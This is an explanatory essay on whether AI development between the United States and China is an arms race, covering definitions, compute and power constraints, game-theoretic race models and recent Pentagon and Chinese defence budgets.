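# Is AI development an arms race, and how far do chips, electricity and supply chains set its pace?

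## What an arms race is, and what AI development physically needs

An arms race is a contest in which rival states build up their armed forces unusually fast, each because the other is doing the same. Since the mid-2010s, politicians, executives and journalists have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to competition between the United States and China, whose companies train most frontier models (the most capable models at a given date). *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by diplomats, economists and security scholars who dispute the description.

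The claim that AI development is an arms race is often paired with a second claim, that its speed depends less on programmers than on chips, electricity and factories. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment, a bet that computing power will stay important. They also list shortages of data or energy among the reasons why progress could slow before 2030. Neither claim implies the other, since a purely commercial industry can run out of electricity, and two states can be in an arms race limited only by money.

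### Wallace's criterion

In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed that an arms race involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations" (quoted in Scharre 2021, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*). The growth has to come from the pressure of the rivalry rather than from domestic politics. Wallace also limited the term to nations with roughly comparable capabilities whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. He took 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation as the historical average, and put growth in arms races above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but they commonly require a rapid rise above normal levels.

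Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, devised a measure of arms races to test whether they lead to war. He fitted a smooth curve to each major power's arms spending, took the two powers' growth rates before a dispute, and multiplied them. Multiplying gives a one-sided build-up a low score. A pair of powers whose spending grows by 12 percent each scores 144, while a pair growing at 22 percent and 2 percent scores only 44. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 escalated to war, compared with 3 of the 71 others.

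Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, records substantial criticism of both the index behind those figures and the choice of disputes. A more important problem for AI is that two states that arm quickly for unrelated reasons score as high on the index as two that arm against each other. Budgets can show that growth is simultaneous and abnormal, but establishing the cause requires looking at what each government decided, when, and in response to what.

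The standard example of an arms race is the naval contest between Britain and Germany before the First World War, though the two countries were slow to begin responding to each other. The historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) starts with the German Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900, which aimed at two German capital ships for every three British ones. Until well after 1906, though, British planners worried more about France and Russia. A German bill of 1908 raised the building rate from three large ships a year to four. After the "Navy Scare" of 1909, Britain responded with a massive building programme and new taxes to pay for it. Germany struggled to raise the revenue to keep up. Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnoughts (the new type of big-gun warship) in service or under construction, against Germany's 26.

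Even here, rivalry was not the only cause. Shipbuilders, navy leagues and political parties in both countries pushed for more ships, and these count as domestic forces under Wallace's definition. Many historians of the Royal Navy now think that Germany had less influence on British policy than in the familiar account. Since the textbook case is this mixed, a mixed verdict on AI should not be surprising.

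### Other kinds of rivalry

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes a security dilemma as a situation in which policies that increase one state's security tend to decrease that of others. It requires no minimum level of spending and no intent to harm. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) argues that this is how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. Making a rival less secure may deter an attack, but the rival's response can cause harm. Scharre gives the example of poison gas. Germany took an interest in chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on them, and the result in the First World War was more suffering on both sides with no great military advantage for either.

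Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and when nobody can tell weapons of attack from weapons of defence. The second condition applies to AI, because a data centre that processes hospital paperwork looks much the same from outside as one that prepares cyberattacks.

In an innovation race, competitors try to be first to a discovery or product, for profit or prestige. In 1998 the company Celera set out to sequence the human genome before a publicly funded project that was already under way. The public project brought its schedule forward, and the two announced their drafts together in June 2000. Each sped up in response to the other, much as the navies had, but neither was building weapons, so reaction alone does not make an arms race.

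The atomic bomb is a useful but awkward comparison for AI because it was both a discovery and a weapon. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, argues that coming first with the bomb mattered in the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second, third or fourth mattered in the Cold War. On his argument, whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a weapon that eclipses the bomb and whether the United States and China are already in an existential struggle. Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that either country will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit world domination, because in late 2025 Chinese laboratories trailed American ones, "but not by years". Wang's argument weakens if the gap widens, or if a very short lead turns out to be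 enough.

Ordinary economic rivalry needs no finish line. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew only 7 percent in Russia, according to figures Scharre takes from the historian Paul Kennedy. Industrial strength became military strength even though British manufacturers were not trying to weaken Russia, so a government may care about a purely commercial contest.

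James Lewis of CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, puts AI in this commercial category. He argues that AI is a software tool, not a weapon, and that dozens of private companies are competing for revenue and market share. This seems right for most of the industry, but private companies can also take part in an arms race, as the private shipyards that built many of the dreadnoughts did. Who orders the work and why is therefore better evidence of an arms race than who owns the factory.

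### Where the phrase "AI arms race" came from

The phrase "AI arms race" became prominent through a narrower worry about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against these weapons. They wrote that the key question was "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting", and they meant a race in actual weapons.

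In July 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country a world-leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. American commentators and officials reacted with alarm, and many came to use "arms race" for AI as a whole, including research, companies and chips. Pentagon officials disagreed about whether such a race had begun. Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, said in 2018 that there might be one, "but we're not yet in it". In 2020 Will Roper, who ran acquisitions for the US Air Force, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was far too small to qualify as an arms race.

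Lewis remarks that people who declare an arms race usually want more spending, grounds for attacking the incumbents, or measures against some risk. He has a point, but their motives are not evidence that the claim is false.

### From wafer to trained model

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, using an enormous quantity of text and other data, to improve the model's predictions. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition, and it is difficult because there is so much of it. Engineers count it in individual arithmetic operations, called FLOP, and call the processing capacity that performs them compute.

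The physical supply chain for AI starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. A chip factory prints circuits onto it layer by layer and then cuts it into processors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on about eight square centimetres of silicon. Nvidia designs the chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it in factories that take years to build.

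A processor also needs memory that can keep up with it. The H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit (two-byte) numbers. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or roughly 1.7 trillion such numbers. The processor therefore has to perform some 590 operations for every number that arrives to avoid being idle part of the time, and slower memory would leave it idle for longer.

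Ordinary circuit boards cannot carry data between the processor and memory fast enough, so manufacturers mount them side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC calls its version CoWoS. A shortage of packaging capacity stops deliveries just as a shortage of processors does.

Eight packaged H100s go into one server, which draws up to about 10 kilowatts. Fast cables and switches link thousands of servers, because the chips have to exchange results continually during training. The servers sit in a building with cooling equipment and backup power. Its grid connection requires lines, transformers and a utility with electricity to sell. A cluster of 16,384 H100s fills 2,048 servers and draws up to 21 megawatts. With a quarter more for cooling and losses, the site needs about 26 megawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a gigawatt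 (GW, a billion watts) would run about 630,000 H100s.

The amount of calculation in a training run is the product of four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, supplies real values. Meta trained it on as many as 16,384 H100s and reported that it got between 38 and 43 percent of their rated speed. Take 40 percent, and suppose that the cluster runs for 68 days, or 5.9 million seconds, without a break:

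16,384 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × (5.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the total Meta published. In practice, hardware failures lengthen the schedule. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period, about one every three hours.

Companies and governments can change each of these factors. Export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before selling listed goods to certain buyers, can reduce the number or speed of the chips a rival gets. Better networks and software raise the share of the chips' speed achieved in practice. A developer with half the chips can still complete the same run by letting it take 136 days. Better algorithmic efficiency doesn't change these factors, but it lowers the total compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

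The formula covers one training run, but developers need chips for other work too. Bengio and colleagues find in the 2026 report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power before it answers. Developers also use the same chips to run experiments and serve paying users.

### The binding constraint

When a product needs several inputs in fixed proportions, the scarcest one decides how much anybody can make. Each input sets a ceiling, and output equals the lowest ceiling. The input that sets it is the binding constraint. Suppose a company has secured the following for the coming year (the supplies are invented, the needs per chip are those of the H100):

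| Input | Supply | Need per chip | Chips it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 |
| HBM stacks | 2,000,000 | 5 | 400,000 |
| Electricity | 320 megawatts | 1.6 kilowatts | 200,000 |

The company can run 200,000 chips. Another 100,000 processors would not raise that number, but another 160 megawatts would raise it to 300,000. At 640 megawatts, the company has enough electricity for 400,000 chips, the same number its memory supply supports, and more power won't help until more memory arrives. Memory has then replaced electricity as the binding constraint, even though the memory supply has not shrunk. So a statement that "the bottleneck is power" or "the bottleneck is chips" needs a date, and usually a country.

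Fixed proportions are a fair assumption for one chip design in one year, but over longer periods the proportions become less fixed. Lewis points out that a developer with weaker chips can combine more of them, or work around the weakness in software. By the formula above, twice as many chips at half the speed give the same total. The slower chips will often use more electricity, so a country short of good chips tends to need more power.

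### Questions to ask of each case

1. Are the moves reciprocal? Parallel growth is not enough, as British shipbuilding before 1908 shows. The evidence to look for is a decision by one side that follows a decision by the other and that officials justified by it.
2. Is the aim military? Most AI chips can serve either purpose, so the answer has to come from who pays, who gets access and what they do with it.
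3. Does each side value its lead over the other more than its own gain? A government that gives up 5 billion dollars to cost its rival 10 billion cares about the lead. A company that only wants profit would refuse that trade.
4. What sets the speed? This means finding the lowest ceiling at the date in question, and asking whether more of that input would really have made things go faster. The answer need not be a physical input. For the German navy it was tax revenue, and for an AI company it may be a law, or its own decision to stop.

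## What formal models of a race predict

Theorists who build formal models of a race assume that the rivals react to each other, then work out where those reactions lead.

### Richardson's equations

In 1939 the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson published a pair of equations for two countries that arm against each other. Write x and y for the two countries' stocks of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt for the speed at which those stocks grow:

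dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Each country builds arms faster when its rival's stock is larger, and more slowly when its own stock is larger, because arms are expensive to keep. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* calls the coefficients for the first effect, k and l, "mutual fear" and those for the second, a and b, "internal brakes". The constants g and h represent grievances, which would make a country arm even against a disarmed neighbour.

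If ab is greater than kl, restraint outweighs fear and each stock settles at a fixed level. If kl is greater and both sides have grievances, both stocks grow without limit.

Suppose that two identical countries start with 50 units of arms each. Every year, each country adds 10 units out of grievance and 0.2 units out of fear for every unit its rival holds, and cuts 0.3 units because of the burden of every unit it holds itself. Each country therefore begins by adding 0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 + 10 = 5 units a year. Growth slows as the stocks rise and stops at 100 units, where the 20 units added by fear and the 10 added by grievance equal the 30 cut because of the burden. Without fear, each country would have come down to about 33 units, so fear triples their arms in this example but doesn't start a runaway race.

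If fear is raised to 0.4 and everything else is unchanged, each country begins by adding 15 units a year. It has about 308 units after ten years and about 1,008 after twenty. Its growth rate falls towards 10 percent a year, which is about Wallace's threshold for an arms race.

### A ceiling on supply

In Richardson's equations, a frightened country can buy as many arms as it wants, but buyers of advanced AI chips are limited by supply while a few factories make all of them. The following illustration extends Richardson's model with invented numbers and is not a result from the literature.

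Let x and y be the two countries' stocks of AI chips, in thousands, with the runaway values unchanged. Both countries buy from the same factories, which can add only 20 thousand chips a year to the combined stock. Each country wants 15 thousand, but the factories divide their output in proportion to the orders, so each gets 10 thousand. After ten years the combined stock is 300 thousand chips, compared with 615 thousand without the limit.

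If the first country's fear doubles to 0.8, it wants 0.8 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 + 10 = 35 thousand chips a year at the start, while the second country still wants 15 thousand. The factories still deliver 20 thousand, of which 14 thousand now go to the first country and 6 thousand to the second. The extra fear moves four thousand chips a year from the second country to the first without increasing total production.

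This holds only while the total supply is fixed. Large orders raise prices, and high prices pay for new factories, so rivalry can speed up total growth after a delay of some years. Two countries with entirely separate suppliers would not compete for the same chips. An export control also changes how a limited supply is divided, but by law instead of by bidding.

### Racing to the precipice

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think, whereas game theorists assume that they do. In game theory, each player chooses the best reply to what the others are doing, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

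Much of the later work on AI competition builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger μ is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

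A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows its own or the other's capability. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so they undercut each other until both reach 0.5, where a further cut would lower a team's payoff. A cut to 0.4, for example, would again raise its chance of winning to 59.5 percent, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.238. Both teams end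 up with half the expected payoff they would have had under total safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

The general rule comes from weighing the same gain against the same loss. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two balance at

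s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. Otherwise everybody chooses total safety. Adding teams or enmity lowers s.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk than strong ones. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety level below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The leader therefore can't raise s above Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, s is at most 0.2, so the leader runs an 80 percent risk of disaster to stay ahead.

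Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. It lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters greatly, because a larger field is more likely to include a team strong enough to be careful without losing the race. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

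The surprising result about information depends heavily on the model's set-up. The teams choose once and never see each other act, so a team may have a reason to gamble because of what it knows, but it can't watch another team slow down and then slow down in response.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

The two-team example resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that people who urge a country to race have this game in mind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least equals the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They write the racer's view as follows, with A's payoff first in each pair:

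| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

They dispute three of these payoffs. They lower mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes loss of control, misuse and preventive war more likely and leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. They lower a lone win from 4 to 3, because a rival slightly behind can steal the leading model or sabotage a data centre before the lead becomes decisive. And they raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5, mainly for the benefits of cooperation:

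| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival who holds back.

After the first two changes, racing gives A either 3 or 1 and holding back gives either 3 or 0, so racing is still never worse. The objection therefore depends on the third change, and succeeds only if mutual restraint is worth more than a lone win. That is plausible if the risks are as large as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe and each side can check on the other, but each condition needs its own evidence.

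A defender of racing can also accept the second matrix but reply that the rival will race anyway. Racing then has a payoff of 1, against 0 for holding back, because most of the danger would exist regardless and holding back would mainly add the danger of domination by the winner. On these payoffs, a state should race if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above two-thirds. The exact figure means little, since the matrices are meant only to rank the outcomes, but every trust dilemma has some such threshold.

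Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so by persuading it that restraint is hopeless. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. They also doubt that China is racing now, which depends on its budgets and plans. Threatening to sabotage a rival's projects might restrain it even if the two sides don't trust each other, but they leave open whether this is worth the risk of military escalation.

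Their answer weakens the claim that a race is inevitable, but it is less helpful to a government that has to guess what its rival is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may well reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

Which of these games applies can depend on the circumstances. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The best choice depends on how far apart they are, how much more the winner gets than the loser, how sure they are that superintelligence can be built, and what a loss of control would cost. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that a disaster is never worse than victory by a fully hated rival.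 Without that assumption, Roussel and colleagues find that a moratorium can serve each state's own interest.

When the states are close together, both race if they think a disaster would do little harm, and both pause if they think it would do very great harm. Between these extremes, the states face either the trust dilemma or a lopsided case in which the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible widens the range in which pausing makes sense. Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing, because concern about AI is rising. They rely partly on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of how a government would weigh the same risk against a rival's lead.

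### A disaster that hits both sides

Tan (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model first circulated in December 2025. In the model, making the possible disaster worse doesn't slow a race that is already under way, because the disaster would strike both rivals whichever one deployed the system. It therefore counts equally against deploying first and coming second, and doesn't affect the choice between them.

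A simplified case with invented numbers shows how. A safe win is worth 10, and deployment has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, which is a loss of 100 for each side. A state that deploys first expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. A state that lets its rival deploy first expects −30, since it runs the same risk and wins nothing. If the loss is 1,000 instead, the two figures are −293 and −300. Going first is better by 7 in both cases. Both states would prefer that nobody deploy, which gives each of them 0, but neither can bring that about alone.

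Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players deploy despite expecting a loss. The region widens as the disaster gets worse, because more deployments carry an expected loss while the advantage of going first stays the same. For the same reason, he expects that smaller disasters, often called warning shots, would not slow the race. He proposes making the deployer liable for the harm to both sides, or requiring the winner to share the prize. No court could collect damages after human extinction, so liability would have to deter deployment beforehand.

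The cancellation depends on the risk being the same whoever goes first. Suppose a rival who felt less pressure would take more time and bring the risk down to 20 percent. The payoff from waiting is then −20, which is better than −23, and the size of the disaster matters again. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference to timing, since their players have not started yet, while his assume that the other side is accelerating. This is a more mathematical form of the disagreement about the trust dilemma, which is over whether one side's restraint can still change what the other side does.

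### Watching a competitor slow down

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examined that question in two models of competing firms, which they think might also apply to the United States and China. In the first, from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop permanently. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and the risk of one stays the same or rises as the leading firm advances. A firm has reason to continue as long as another month of development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster in that month. If the gain is 3 percent and the risk is 1 percent, it continues. Once the risk exceeds the gain, the firm would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too.

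If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If the news travels too slowly, an equilibrium appears in which both race forever and disaster is certain. The same equilibrium appears if each firm believes the other is probably the kind that never stops. But faster news does not always help, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early.

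In the second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge. Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year, and that safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development. If both firms keep their capabilities level with safety knowledge, their profits grow by 5 percent a year with no risk of disaster. They are jointly better off doing this than racing if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 5 percent a year.

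That isn't enough to make pacing stable, because either firm might still gain by pulling ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, both are possible, and the firms' expectations of each other matter. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Openness usually hurts in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but it helps here because these firms can react to what they see.

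### How much faster a race might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of racing. In the model, three AI companies divide their compute between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Companies that race complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Companies that follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

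Gan separates two causes of the gap. Each company ignores part of the danger that its speed creates for the others, and each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. In his main case, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk, averaged over which cause is removed first. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the prize accounts for 44 percent.

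These shares are partly a product of the method. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then adjusts the strength of the prize until they choose to do so. The method therefore attributes to the prize whatever the other motives don't explain. For a period shorter than about 13 months, no strength of the prize reproduces the assumed split.

One company that slows down alone slows the race much less than a rule for every company would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the race, since it covers safety audits but not speed. But if every company published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. Gan notes that real releases fall well short of this because they come late and leave things out.

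The assumption about compute matters as much as the prize. In the model, compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so it grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months. That growth makes it hard to slow down through restraint alone. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research extends the 18-month timeline only to 22.1 months. By Gan's formula, extending it to 69 months would require cutting that share from 50 percent to about 0.06 percent. If chips or electricity ran short and compute grew more slowly, all three companies would take longer even without a rule.

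### Measured and assumed inputs

Hardly any number in these models is a measurement.

| Model | Crucial assumption | What restrains the players | Basis of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams choose once, without seeing each other act | Less enmity, usually fewer teams | All assumed |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Mutual restraint is worth more than a lone win | Confidence that the rival will hold back | An argued ranking of outcomes |
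| Roussel and colleagues | Losing control can be worse than losing the race | A high perceived cost of losing control | A 15% risk from racing, based on surveys; the rest assumed |
| Tan | The disaster counts equally for first and second | Liability or a shared prize | Assumed, including almost nothing for second place |
| Fudenberg and Koh, first model | Stopping is permanent | Quick news of a rival's stop, and trust | General formulas, with no AI data |
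| Fudenberg and Koh, second model | Firms can slow down and resume | High risk and visible capabilities | General formulas, with no AI data |
| Gan | Compute keeps doubling every six months | A common rule, or instant publication | Scenario judgments, assumptions and fitted values |

The 15 percent is based on surveys of opinion, in which between 38 and 51 percent of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. The surveys show that many specialists are worried, but they do not measure how often racing would end in disaster. Gan's figures of 18 months and 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he presents them as a scenario, not as estimates.

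Nobody can observe enmity directly, and there are no past losses of control over a superintelligence to count. Some of the other inputs can be measured: how quickly each side obtains compute, how far the second developer trails the first, and how long a company keeps a new model secret from rivals.

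## Military budgets and national plans in the United States and China

Under Wallace's definition, whether a rivalry is an arms race depends on military spending, much of which governments publish. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied the definition to AI in 2021 and again in 2025, and both times concluded that there was no arms race. The Pentagon's April 2026 budget request is a harder test of that conclusion.

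### Scharre's argument

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares AI to electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks, which armies use but which are not considered weapons. A country that adopts AI across its industries becomes more productive, and these gains compound. Scharre therefore expects the largest long-term advantages to come from civilian uses. Countries may be racing to adopt AI without being in an arms race.

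The United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions of comparable strength and closely linked foreign policies, but in Scharre's view their military spending on AI does not meet the spending condition. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had counted about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, or 0.7 percent of a total above $700 billion. Private investment was much larger, but little of it went into weapons, so including it would make the contest look bigger but less like an arms race.

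The 0.7 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a share and Wallace's criterion is about growth. A programme that doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion and again to $4 billion is growing far faster than Wallace's threshold, but is still under 0.6 percent of a $700 billion budget. Spending on military AI may already have been growing quickly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year. The $800 million is less than a fifth of what Bloomberg Government found for the year before, so whether military AI meets the criterion also depends heavily on what counts as AI.

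Scharre calls the situation a security dilemma instead, and worries mainly about speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Each side might automate more of its forces to keep up, until commanders could no longer control or end a battle. High-speed trading programs have similarly contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, but there is no equivalent authority that can halt fighting between countries.

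Scharre also fears that militaries will skip tests to field a system before a rival does. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The case shows the danger of rushing tests, but the pressure came from a funding deadline, not from a foreign competitor.

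In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre recalled a Bloomberg count from a couple of years earlier that put AI at about 1 percent of Pentagon spending. "That's not even a priority," he said. He described an "adoption competition" in which the best American labs are perhaps 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while the US military is 5 to 10 years behind the labs. On those figures, which military learns to use AI well matters much more than which country has the better model.

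### The American budget for 2027

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, requests $58.5 billion in its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) for AI and for systems that connect the sensors and weapons of the different services. This is 4 percent of the total request of $1.45 trillion, or four times the share Scharre gives.

Most of it, $46 billion, is for an "AI Arsenal". According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the department now buys clusters of AI chips piecemeal and wants government-owned computing centres, some beside regional military commands, along with portable ones for use in the field. Edwards's news report *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (2026) puts the initiative's supercomputing at $29.5 billion.

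The $46 billion would cover several years, so comparing it with one year's budget exaggerates the share. It also depends on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a type of budget law that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that leading Republicans on the appropriations committees had dismissed the idea of such a bill by July 2026. Without the Arsenal's $46 billion, $12.5 billion remains, which is at most 1.1 percent of the $1.1 trillion the department requested in ordinary annual funding. Scharre's figure of 1 percent is therefore still about right unless the bill passes, in which case it is badly out of date.

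The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its drone office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. But an official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request brings together unmanned programmes from across the department, so much of the increase may be reorganisation. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget. The Senate's version of the spending bill adds $3 billion for the group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*.

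Drone funding is also not the same as AI funding. Scharre told Rodriguez that most drones on the front lines in Ukraine are remotely controlled. Even if all the money for drones and counter-drone defences counted as AI funding, the two requests together would be about 9 percent of the total.

The growth of the whole military budget, which is what Wallace measured, is much clearer. The department's figures, in billions of dollars, are:

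| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | 848.3 | 857.6 | 1,100.0 |
| Reconciliation and supplemental funds | 13.6 | 151.5 | 350.0 |
| Total | 861.9 | 1,009.1 | 1,450.0 |
| Growth over the year before | | 17% | 44% |

These figures are the sums that Congress allows the department to commit, not adjusted for inflation, while Wallace used actual spending. Even so, growth of 17 percent is well above his threshold of 10 percent. The Senate committee's bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion. If Congress passed that bill but no reconciliation bill, growth in 2027 would be at most 9 percent, just below the threshold.

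Rivalry with China is certainly one reason for the US military build-up, but the strategy and budget documents do not show that it is the main one. The department's strategy lists deterring China as one of four priorities, after defending the US homeland. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China alongside Russia, Iran and North Korea, and also cites low munitions stocks and years of budgets that lagged inflation. The request for reconciliation money includes $36 billion for "Warrior Ethos", mostly for repairing barracks and other buildings. A war with Iran that began in February 2026 added further costs.

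### The Chinese side of the comparison

An arms race requires abnormal growth in military spending in at least two countries. China's government announced a 7.2 percent increase in its defence budget each year from 2023 to 2025, which is above Wallace's historical average but below his threshold. Outside analysts generally believe that the announced budget omits some military spending. That would make actual spending higher than announced, but it is little evidence of how fast spending is growing.

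China's announced military budget has no line for AI. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University estimated, from a sample of published contracts, that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, the same order of magnitude as American figures at the time. The estimate excludes secret purchases and is now five years old.

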